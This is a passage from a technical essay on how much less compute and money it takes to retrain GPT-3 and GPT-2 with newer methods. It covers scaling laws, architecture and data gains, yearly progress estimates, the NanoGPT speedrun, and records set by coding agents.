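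The figure of 1.6 is still rough because it comes from applying a formula fitted to models of at most 16 billion parameters to one more than ten times larger, trained on different text. The formula also doesn't account for data quality. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast written before GPT-4's release, uses the original coefficients to calculate almost the same loss for GPT-3 (2.002) and Gopher (1.993), but GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%.

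A bad split wastes a larger share of compute as the budget grows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that switching from Kaplan and colleagues' rule to DeepMind's cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels. The corrected formula gives a similar result. A developer who started from GPT-3's split and followed the old rule up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 4.3 times as much compute as one with the best split. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed each rule exactly, but acknowledge that for many models outsiders don't know which rule the developer used.

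A developer can correct the split between model size and data only once. At the optimum, changing the split in either direction raises the loss, so someone retraining Chinchilla would gain almost nothing by adjusting it. Later improvements have to come from better architectures, optimisers and data. The correction also requires enough text. A model of GPT-3's size would be the best size only with about 12 times GPT-3's compute, and DeepMind estimates it would then need 3.7 trillion tokens.

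### How data and architecture change the ratio

The best ratio depends partly on the training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found an optimum of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two newer collections of web text. The ratio barely changed with compute or the method used to select the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite earlier work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls as data quality improves. For a dense model these differences hardly matter, because a twofold error in the ratio wastes little compute.

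The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the tokenizer, because tokenizers differ in how much text they fit into each token. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) compared tokenizers that average different numbers of bytes per token and found that the best number of bytes per parameter stayed nearly constant. The best number of tokens per parameter therefore falls as each token holds more text. If a new tokenizer fits 25% more text into each token, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter becomes 16, and a developer who keeps using 20 trains on more text than intended.

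Mixture-of-experts models need a different ratio of training tokens to parameters than dense models do. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that as the number of experts (the sub-networks) rises, the best model has fewer active parameters and trains on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) tested models at five compute budgets. As each token used a smaller share of the model, the best total size rose, the best active size fell, and the lowest achievable loss fell at every budget. Data and active size may still need to grow together, as *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis. But a developer who retrains a dense model as a mixture of experts cannot simply use 20 tokens per active parameter.

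### Small models trained past the optimum

Most developers now train on far more text per parameter than is compute-optimal. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected published figures for 257 models.

| Type of model | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Dense, under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
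| Mixture of experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

The compute-optimal split minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model half the size needs about half the compute per token. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds this compute to DeepMind's formula and concludes that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer.

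By the corrected formula, a model half the size of the 51-billion-parameter model above reaches the same loss if it trains on 2.6 trillion tokens, which takes 29% more training compute. The smaller model uses about 5 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP for each token it processes for users. If a FLOP costs the same in training and in use, these savings cover the cost of the extra training after 1.8 trillion tokens, or 1.8 billion requests of 1,000 tokens each.

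Retraining on the same budget can use up its gain on a smaller model that is cheaper to run. With GPT-3's compute, a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens would match GPT-3's loss and cost about an eleventh as much to run. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 6.5 trillion tokens would be cheaper still, but its loss would be 2.033, worse than GPT-3's. This split of compute has a compute multiplier of about 0.5 relative to GPT-3's, so the rest of the training recipe would have to be twice as efficient to match GPT-3.

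Even 0.5 may be optimistic. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ratios. So when a small modern model matches an older, larger one trained with the same compute, the equal scores understate how much its recipe has improved, because some of the gain went into reducing the compute needed to run it.

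## Better architectures, optimisers and data

Correcting GPT-3's split between model size and data would have saved about 40% of its compute. Since 2020, researchers have also improved the network's design, the optimiser and, perhaps most of all, the training text. In controlled tests, most of these changes have compute multipliers between 1.1 and 3, and combining several changes gains less than the product of their multipliers. Estimates of overall progress reach 60 times a year, but the highest don't measure what the original developer could gain by repeating an old run.

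### Refinements to the transformer

GPT-3 is a transformer, the attention-based design from 2017 that nearly all large language models still use. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute later refinements save. They trained small transformers with about 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

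| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Normalisation rescales the network's internal values to keep them in a usable range, and RMSNorm is a simpler version. Before attention compares two tokens' vectors, rotary encoding rotates each vector by an angle that depends on its token's position, so the comparison reflects how far apart the tokens are. An activation function is the non-linear step between matrix multiplications, and SwiGLU is one that uses one set of values to scale another.

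GPT-3 already normalised before each layer and used the Adam optimiser, so retraining it can't add those two improvements. The product of the rotary, SwiGLU and RMSNorm multipliers is about 1.8.

Even 1.8 is probably too high, because the gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes at once. Based on the separate multipliers, the older design should have needed 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much according to curves fitted across many model sizes, or 2.7 times according to individual training runs. Their explanation is that the parts of a modern model suit each other, so putting one old part into it does more harm than that part did in an older model.

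These models were tiny and processed only 128 tokens at a time, and the benefit of a position encoding probably depends on the length of the text. Some refinements matter more for stability than for efficiency. RMSNorm saves little compute, but it makes training more reliable, which helps developers use a large budget.

### Newer optimisers

Plain gradient descent moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much that parameter contributed to the error. Adam and its variant AdamW keep running averages of past gradients and use them to give each parameter its own step size. Gundlach and colleagues found that AdamW's advantage over plain gradient descent stayed about the same as their models grew.

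Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix. A few directions usually dominate the update to that matrix, and Muon evens them out so that weaker directions also contribute to each step. It became known through attempts to set speed records for retraining GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments don't cover Muon because they only include innovations up to 2023.

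Comparisons between optimisers depend heavily on tuning. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work in which plain gradient descent came very close to Adam with the right settings. A large gain for a new optimiser is therefore convincing only if the researchers tuned the old one just as carefully. GPT-3 was already trained with Adam, so a repeat would have less to gain from a better optimiser than the 1.67 in the table.

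### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts uses only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token, so it can store more than a dense network with the same compute per token and reach a lower loss for the same number of FLOP. In each layer with experts, a small router scores them for every token and selects the few with the highest scores.

Published claims for the saving vary widely, and the careful comparisons show smaller savings. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed the literature and settled on a multiplier of at most 2. One study they cite found slightly less than 2, and another, which held compute equal, found substantially less. A third reported a larger gain but without a controlled comparison at equal compute. Since then, better methods for choosing the number of experts have appeared, which may save more in larger runs.

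Sending tokens between chips also tends to lower utilisation, which offsets some of the saving. If switching to experts lowers utilisation by a third, a compute multiplier of 2 saves only a quarter of the GPU-hours.

### Filtering the training text

Raw web pages contain a lot of spam, duplication and broken formatting, and training uses as many FLOP on a token of spam as on a token of a textbook. Filtering therefore increases how much a model learns per FLOP. Researchers compare filters by models' scores on test questions, because loss is a poor measure when some texts are easier to predict than others.

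DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project, trains models with the same recipe on different datasets, so differences in scores come from the data. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the DCLM team claims a tenfold saving for its own filtered dataset. Most of the older web datasets in its comparison were within a factor of 3 of each other, in runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues treat a factor of 3 as the most that better data has contributed, and call even that highly uncertain.

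*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a larger figure. Patel and Han chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text that improves a model. Patel and Han scored every model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

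Better data had a compute multiplier of 12.0 over the six years, and better model recipes had one of 3.7. Multiplying these would give 44, but changing both together gained only about 15, so the new recipe added about a quarter to the gain from the new data. This is hard to reconcile with another result from the same study, in which adding separate effects for data and recipe explains 88% of the variation in scores. The 88% comes from single runs at a smaller budget, so I would trust the direct comparison more.

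A repeat of GPT-3 would probably gain less than a factor of 12 from its data. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and Patel and Han suspect that large models suffer less from bad text because they have spare capacity. Strict filtering also shrinks the dataset. If a developer keeps 5% of a 10-trillion-token collection, a run of 1 trillion tokens has to go through the remaining text twice, and more repetition eventually hurts the model. OpenAI had also already filtered GPT-3's web text.

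Which training data works best also depends on the test. The Pile is larger and more varied than OpenWebText, but models trained on it did worse on OLMES, probably because its patents, legal opinions and scientific papers help little with everyday multiple-choice questions. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) contrasts Llama 2, which learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, with Qwen3, whose training text included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 may well know more about things that benchmarks don't test, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. A multiplier measured on benchmarks includes the gain from choosing data to suit them, so it overstates the gain on tasks that the developer did not have in mind.

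### Synthetic data

Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, such as worked exercises or cleaned-up versions of web pages. It can include explanations of each step, leave out irrelevant material and cover subjects that are rare on the web. Microsoft's small Phi models are the best-known early example. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, but they consider its effectiveness a central open question because there is a limit to how far developers can filter the existing web.

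Generating synthetic training text also takes compute. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to produce 1 trillion tokens, almost two-thirds of the compute used to train GPT-3. The usual FLOP count for the final training run excludes this, so a same-budget comparison should add it unless the developer gets the text for free.

### Multiplying the gains for GPT-3

An informal estimate from early 2024, by someone who was not a machine-learning practitioner, combined gains like these for GPT-3. By this estimate, OpenAI would need about 170 times less compute and 413 times less hardware to train an equally capable model four years on. A cluster with the same peak speed as the original 10,000 V100s would then finish in under an hour instead of 14.8 days.

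| Factor | Central value | Author's range | Value from other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer refinements | 2.5 | 1.25–6 | at most 1.8 |
| Mixture of experts | 2.5 | 1.25–5 | at most 2 |
| Unpublished improvements | 3.5 | 1.5–13 | – |
| Split between size and data | 3.0 | 1.5–4.5 | 1.6 |
| Data quality | 2.2 | 1–6 | about 3 |
| Hardware utilisation | 2.5 | 1.7–3.3 | 2.1 |

The central values multiply to 361, or 144 without hardware utilisation. The published totals are higher because the author drew random values from a distribution for each factor, multiplied them and took the median product. The results vary very widely, with a 27% chance that the hardware saving exceeds 1,000.

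The author knew that the gains might overlap and tried to set each one assuming the earlier changes had already been made. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that such overlaps can be large, but nobody has measured them for this set of changes.

The author also expected gains to shrink at scale, and so reduced two estimates to 2.5. The one for refinements came down from a sixfold saving in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and the one for mixture of experts from published claims of four to seven. These discounts were sensible but may have been too small. Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA used rotary encoding but was otherwise very similar to Chinchilla in compute, data and design, and the two scored about the same on benchmarks.

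The unpublished factor is a guess, based partly on open models' failure to match OpenAI's in 2023 and partly on Google's Gemini Ultra, which seemed no better at language than GPT-4 despite an estimated four to five times the compute. Mixture of experts or better fine-tuning could explain OpenAI's lead equally well. The author also uses the popularity of OpenAI's models as evidence for the mixture-of-experts factor, so the estimate may count the same lead twice. Without the unpublished factor, it falls from 170 to about 49.

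The last column of the table gives a total of about 18 times less compute and 37 times less hardware. These totals use the factor of 1.6 for the split from DeepMind's corrected formula, and Llama 3's 41% as the new utilisation. Data quality is the most doubtful entry. If DCLM's tenfold claim held for GPT-3, compute would fall by a factor of about 59 instead of 18. Any overlap between the factors would lower both figures.

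### Yearly rates of progress

Other researchers measure the total gain rather than the effect of each change. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The result depends considerably on how much compute the original model used. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy about two-thirds of the way through training, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

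Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a version of DeepMind's loss formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. In their version, each year's progress acts like extra parameters and extra data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8 times a year. This is best read as a historical rate, because the data end in 2023 and leave out fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining.

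*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, an essay revised in 2026, cites two similar estimates of yearly progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4, and a study of open models found a factor of about 3 after removing the fall in hardware prices. These figures add only modest support, since one is a guess and the other is based on a price trend.

The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the study's authors, concedes that this could bias the result badly. It cites Parker Whitfill's critique that true growth could be up to nine times slower.

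A newer method gives faster growth. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related capability to training compute F:

> capability = k·ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the recipe. The team estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

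Dividing by such a small k makes the answer unstable. The rate is 4× a year with k from Llama 2 alone and 20× with k from Llama 3.1. The full range is 1× to 50×. The researchers excluded models that had learned from stronger ones, which suits a question about the original developer.

The highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a quick analysis from an AI safety research institute. It takes a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks and, for each score, fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. The median line implies a 16-fold gain per year, and a weighted average implies a 57-fold gain.

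The separate lines in the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* have slopes ranging from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and the steepest covers less than seven months of 2025. One critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had inflated the results because their developers used exceptional amounts of compute. Dropping both lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. The estimates still have other problems, because later models may have been trained specifically for the benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include.

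| Estimate | Models | Gain per year | Stated range | Over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65 | 6× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – | 8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | – | 19× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3 | 64× |
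| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models | 6× | 1–50 | 1,300× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including fine-tuning | 10× | 2–50 | 10,000× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200 | 66,000× to 13 million× |

The last column shows why the faster rates are unsuitable for a long gap. At 10 times a year, efficiency would have grown a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds that hard to believe because the two designs are not so different. It suggests that much of the measured progress came from better data and from a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

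### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. As training compute C grew, the part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs.

Different exponents make the compute multiplier depend on the budget. Suppose the old design's loss above the floor is A·C^(−a) and the new design's is B·C^(−b). Setting the two equal gives the compute that the old design needs to match a new model trained with C FLOP. Dividing that by C gives:

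> compute multiplier = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents a and b are equal, the multiplier doesn't depend on compute, C. With the measured exponents, the transformer's multiplier is proportional to about C^0.39, so it grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments it was 7.9 at a high loss and 29 at a lower one. The post-2017 refinements barely changed the exponent, so their multiplier is nearly the same at every scale.

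Together, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues count raise training efficiency about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, but 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets of about 10²² FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the larger gain comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. A small developer therefore saw far less progress than the yearly rates suggest, even with access to the same methods.

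The 3,360 figure is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that such results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter puts the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the curve passes through the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The choice of baseline matters even more for a repeat of GPT-3. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over dense transformers stays at a factor of 2. GPT-3 was already a dense transformer, so a developer who retrains it cannot gain again from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the largest improvement in the record. Rates measured from 2012 are therefore a poor guide to what the repeat would save.

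Historical rates also come from a period when budgets grew about fourfold a year. Part of the apparently steady invention came from developers moving to larger scales, where existing methods give larger gains. Retraining with the same number of FLOP misses that part because the scale doesn't change, but retraining with the same amount of money recovers some of it because cheaper operations allow a larger run.

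### Catching up with a stronger model

MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has, while frontier progress means reaching a capability for the first time. Catch-up is easier to measure and probably faster. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train on its answers. They also know the goal is achievable and may know roughly how the first developer reached it.

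Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of its training compute. The apparent compute multiplier of more than 30 leaves out the compute used to train BERT. The two runs together took 103% of BERT's compute, so distillation would have saved nothing for a developer without a stronger model to learn from.

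OpenAI was in that position with GPT-3 in 2020. Catch-up rates therefore overstate what it could have gained from the same budget with better methods alone. To avoid this problem, the 2024 estimate for GPT-3 excluded any technique that needs a model at least as good as GPT-3. It made an exception for one kind of filter, for which GPT-4 had labelled 100,000 sample texts, on the grounds that people could have done the labelling for about €25,000.

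A developer who repeats GPT-3 today can freely use stronger models, so the catch-up rate fits that project better. Some of the gain comes from compute that other companies paid for. The gain should also shrink as the new model approaches the capability of the models it learns from.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU. Epoch AI uses this comparison to estimate a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. But OpenAI had far stronger models by then and may have used them to train gpt-oss-20b, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better training recipe and how much from models that weren't available in 2020.

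## Training GPT-2 again, 2019 to 2026

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 predecessor to GPT-3, is small enough for individuals to retrain, and several have published their costs. The cost of matching it fell about 590-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73 in January 2026. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 6. The rest came from using the chips more efficiently and needing far fewer operations.

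### What OpenAI rented in 2019

The $43,000 is an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla. Willison (2026) quotes his calculation, which is based on using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each.

Karpathy calls the 32 units chips, but $8 an hour was Google's price for a TPU v3 board, which has four chips, eight cores and a peak of about 420 TFLOP/s. At $2 an hour each, 32 chips would have cost about $10,800 for the week, so the $43,000 must be for 32 boards, or 256 cores.

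So in 2019 a dollar an hour rented 52.5 TFLOP/s of peak performance. In January 2026 an H100 cost about $3 an hour, so a dollar an hour rented 330 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 6.3 times as much. Treating the 32 units as single chips while keeping the $8 price would overstate the hardware gain, at more than 20 times, and understate the gain from better software.

The length of the original run is less certain. Morales gives the same $256 an hour for GPT-2 in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, but says the number of hours is unknown. If OpenAI needed two weeks instead of one, the original cost and every saving calculated from it would double.

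### Where the saving came from

Karpathy has retrained GPT-2 with two different programs. In 2024 he used llm.c, which implements the training in low-level code. The run took 24 hours on eight H100s, which together cost $28 an hour, for a total of $672. His newer program, *nanochat* (2025), covers every stage from raw text to a working chatbot. In January 2026 it took 3.04 hours on eight H100s to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language.

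The saving can be divided into three factors. GPT-2's boards could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 168 hours at peak speed. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 trained on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, which implies about 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a utilisation of 12%. The January run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 50% utilisation. The table's figures for llm.c are based on an assumed 30 billion tokens.

| | llm.c, 2024 | nanochat, January 2026 |
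|---|---|---|
| Cost | $672 | $73 |
| Total saving since 2019 | 64× | 590× |
| More peak performance per rental dollar | 5.4× | 6.3× |
| Higher utilisation | 3.6× | 4.2× |
| Fewer operations | 3.3× | 22× |

The figure in the hardware row is fairly certain, but the split between the last two rows depends on the token count, which OpenAI did not publish. If GPT-2 saw three times as many tokens as assumed, its utilisation was 35%. Better utilisation would then account for a factor of only 1.4 in nanochat's saving, and fewer operations would account for a factor of 67. Their product is 94 either way.

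Most of the difference between Karpathy's two remakes comes from the training recipe. The llm.c run kept GPT-2's size and general design and gained mainly from better web text. For nanochat, he trained a smaller model on about 9 billion tokens with newer methods, including the Muon optimiser. The remakes also had different targets. The llm.c model matched GPT-2 on a single test, HellaSwag, so part of the jump from 3.3 to 22 may come from the change of test.

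Over seven years, the cost of training GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year, of which hardware contributed only 1.3-fold. The hardware gain was slower than the 41% annual growth in NVIDIA chips' FP16 performance per dollar of purchase price. It compares a Google chip at list price with an H100 that was already more than three years old, so it shows what one renter gained rather than the pace of chip design.

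### The record since January, at current rents

Karpathy keeps a public leaderboard of how long nanochat takes to train a model that beats GPT-2. The times exclude evaluation and logging, so a complete session costs a little more.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | FP8 arithmetic and a larger model |
| 5 February | 2.76 | Batches of 1 million tokens |
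| 4 March | 2.02 | NVIDIA's ClimbMix training text |
| By 11 March | 1.80 | About 20 changes found by AI agents |

The last row comes from The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026).

Switching to FP8 saved only 4% of the time, even though it doubles the H100's peak speed, because each step ran faster but improved the model slightly less. New training text saved 27%, more than any other change on the list. Some of that saving may come from text that happens to suit CORE, since the project only has to beat GPT-2 on those 22 tests.

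The 1.80-hour run uses 14.4 GPU-hours, compared with 24.3 for the January run. Its current cost depends on which of the autumn's H100 prices applies.

| H100 price per hour | January run | 1.80-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (completed rentals, mid-October) | $67 | $39 |
| $2.95 (28 November) | $72 | $42 |
| $3.53 (median advertised price, mid-October) | $86 | $51 |
| $4.50 (Nebius list price, October) | $109 | $65 |

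The most realistic cost is $51, because somebody renting one server for an afternoon pays an advertised price. That is about 850 times less than in 2019. At $3.53 an hour, a dollar rents only 5.3 times as much peak performance as it did in 2019, down from 6.3 times in January. All the progress in this repeat during 2026 therefore came from software and data, and rising rental prices offset part of it.

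### Same chips, same data, same loss

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, comes closer to isolating the effect of software. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight H100s to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 or less on a fixed set of web pages as quickly as possible. They may change almost anything except the stream of training and test text. Because loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target, with less than a 1% chance of passing by luck.

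The starting point was Karpathy's llm.c version of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes to train in May 2024. By January 2025 the record was 3 minutes. Five of the roughly 20 records in between cut the time by much more than the rest.

| Date | Change | Minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43× |
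| October 2024 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26× |
| October 2024 | New activation function, normalised attention, some layers starting at zero | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47× |
| November 2024 | Shortcuts that carry early values to later layers | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32× |
| November 2024 | Attention over long sequences, limited to a window | 7.2 → 5.0 | 1.43× |

These five multiply to a factor of 5, and the smaller records account for the remaining factor of 3. The activation function in the third row, ReLU², sets negative values to zero and squares positive ones, which takes very little compute. Normalised attention rescales the vectors that attention compares, so that no pair of tokens dominates just because its vectors are large. The change in the last row used FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool that skips the parts of the attention calculation outside the window.

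Progress then became slower and more intricate. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, written by a contestant, describes how the record fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025. By its rough estimates, changes to the model and training method saved a total of 19 seconds, and engineering saved 9. One change that saved about 4 seconds was to update the parameters that represent words on every other step instead of every step. Another was to start each training sequence at the beginning of a document, so that the model doesn't learn from text that begins mid-sentence.

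The record reached 81.2 seconds in May 2026, according to djdumpling, a student blogger at Yale whose team set it. Wang (2026) reports 77.3 seconds in June, which is 35 times faster than at the start. Training became 15 times faster in the first eight months, but only 2.3 times faster in the next seventeen.

### Fewer operations or faster ones

Most of the speed-up seems to have come from training on fewer tokens rather than from better hardware utilisation, though contestants put great effort into utilisation. Jordan gives 10 billion tokens for the 45-minute run and 0.73 billion for the 3-minute run. Training time fell by a factor of 15 and the number of tokens by a factor of 13.7, so tokens were processed only about 1.1 times as fast.

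METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, cites Hans Gundlach's fuller analysis of the records. Gundlach, whose experiments with small transformers appear in the previous section, had AI tools estimate the tokens and FLOP behind each record up to 2026. Again, changes that did not reduce the number of FLOP contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The estimates are approximate, but they agree with Jordan's counts.

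Engineering still matters. The llm.c program was already highly optimised, so little idle capacity remained to recover. Some engineering also only offset the extra computation that the new methods required. Muon, for instance, needs extra calculations at every step, and dividing them among the eight GPUs cut the training time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. Better engineering could have sped up the original GPT-2 training run much more, because it ran at perhaps 12% utilisation.

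Gundlach attributes more of the saving between 2019 and 2024 to hardware than the table above does. The calculation uses 1,979 TFLOP/s as the H100's peak, which is its 16-bit rating with sparsity. This gives a hardware gain of 11 times and a utilisation gain of about 2 times. With the rating without sparsity, 989 TFLOP/s, the hardware gain is about 5.5 times and the utilisation gain about 4 times.

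Two estimates of the gain since 2019 differ widely, partly because they measure different things. According to METR, Gundlach finds a 75-fold fall in cost and Parker Whitfill a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware. Gundlach's figure appears to be $50,000 divided by $672, in which case it includes cheaper hardware and stops in 2024. Whitfill's includes the move to 16-bit arithmetic, which the TPUs of 2019 already used for matrix multiplication, so OpenAI could not have gained the full speed-up. They agree more closely on the FLOP needed for a given result, which both find fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. The 22-fold reduction for nanochat works out to a factor of 1.56 a year, though that includes better training text and rests on an uncertain token count for GPT-2.

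Gundlach combines the speedrun's gains with those from better data and puts the total saving for the smallest GPT-2 at around 300-fold. The data part comes from Karpathy, who matched that model on HellaSwag with under 10 billion tokens, instead of the 100 billion that OpenAI may have used. The total should be treated with caution because 100 billion tokens is about 800 per parameter, far past the compute-optimal point. Much of the tenfold saving attributed to better data comes from avoiding that excess training, and a developer whose original run divided compute sensibly between model size and training data could not save that much.

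METR also sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by where each idea came from, with the help of an AI coding tool.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented in the competition | 1.6× |

Simple or moderately difficult changes produced about 21 of the 31-fold speed-up at that point. Most of the gain came from carefully applying published methods, which is encouraging for anyone repeating an old run, though it took a great deal of work. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. A 77-second run on eight H100s costs about 60 cents, so a 1% improvement saves less than a cent per run. On a $10 million run, it would save $100,000 if the improvement carried over.

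### Records set by coding agents

AI agents now do some of this work. METR counted four records up to April 2026 that the official history credits jointly to an agent and a person. None involved a deep new idea, but one of the agents found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled program ignored a setting for the attention window.

The most detailed public trial is *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), in which the AI company Prime Intellect had two coding agents work for two weeks on a separate track of the speedrun. Contestants on this track may change only the optimiser and related settings, while the model, data and architecture are fixed. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, however long each step takes.

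The agents were OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

The agents' 2% lead was small, and it built on people's work. They could read other contestants' submissions, and the central part of Claude Code's winning entry, a variant of Muon, came from one of those submissions. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Claude Code often stopped and waited for instructions, while Codex could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

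Prime Intellect used GPUs that would otherwise have been idle. At the late-November rent of $6.88 an hour, the same H200 time would cost about $96,000, far more than GPT-2's original training. In its July study of the main competition, METR similarly estimated, after spending more than $10,000 on agents, that the budget at which people become better value than agents is somewhere between zero and $3,000.

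Agents have improved the main record too. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes changes, tests them and uses the results to choose the next experiment. Wang credits this system with the June record, which cut the time by 3% from 79.7 seconds. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a later, larger comparison, with 153 autonomous runs across 18 models.

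### How far the gains carry over

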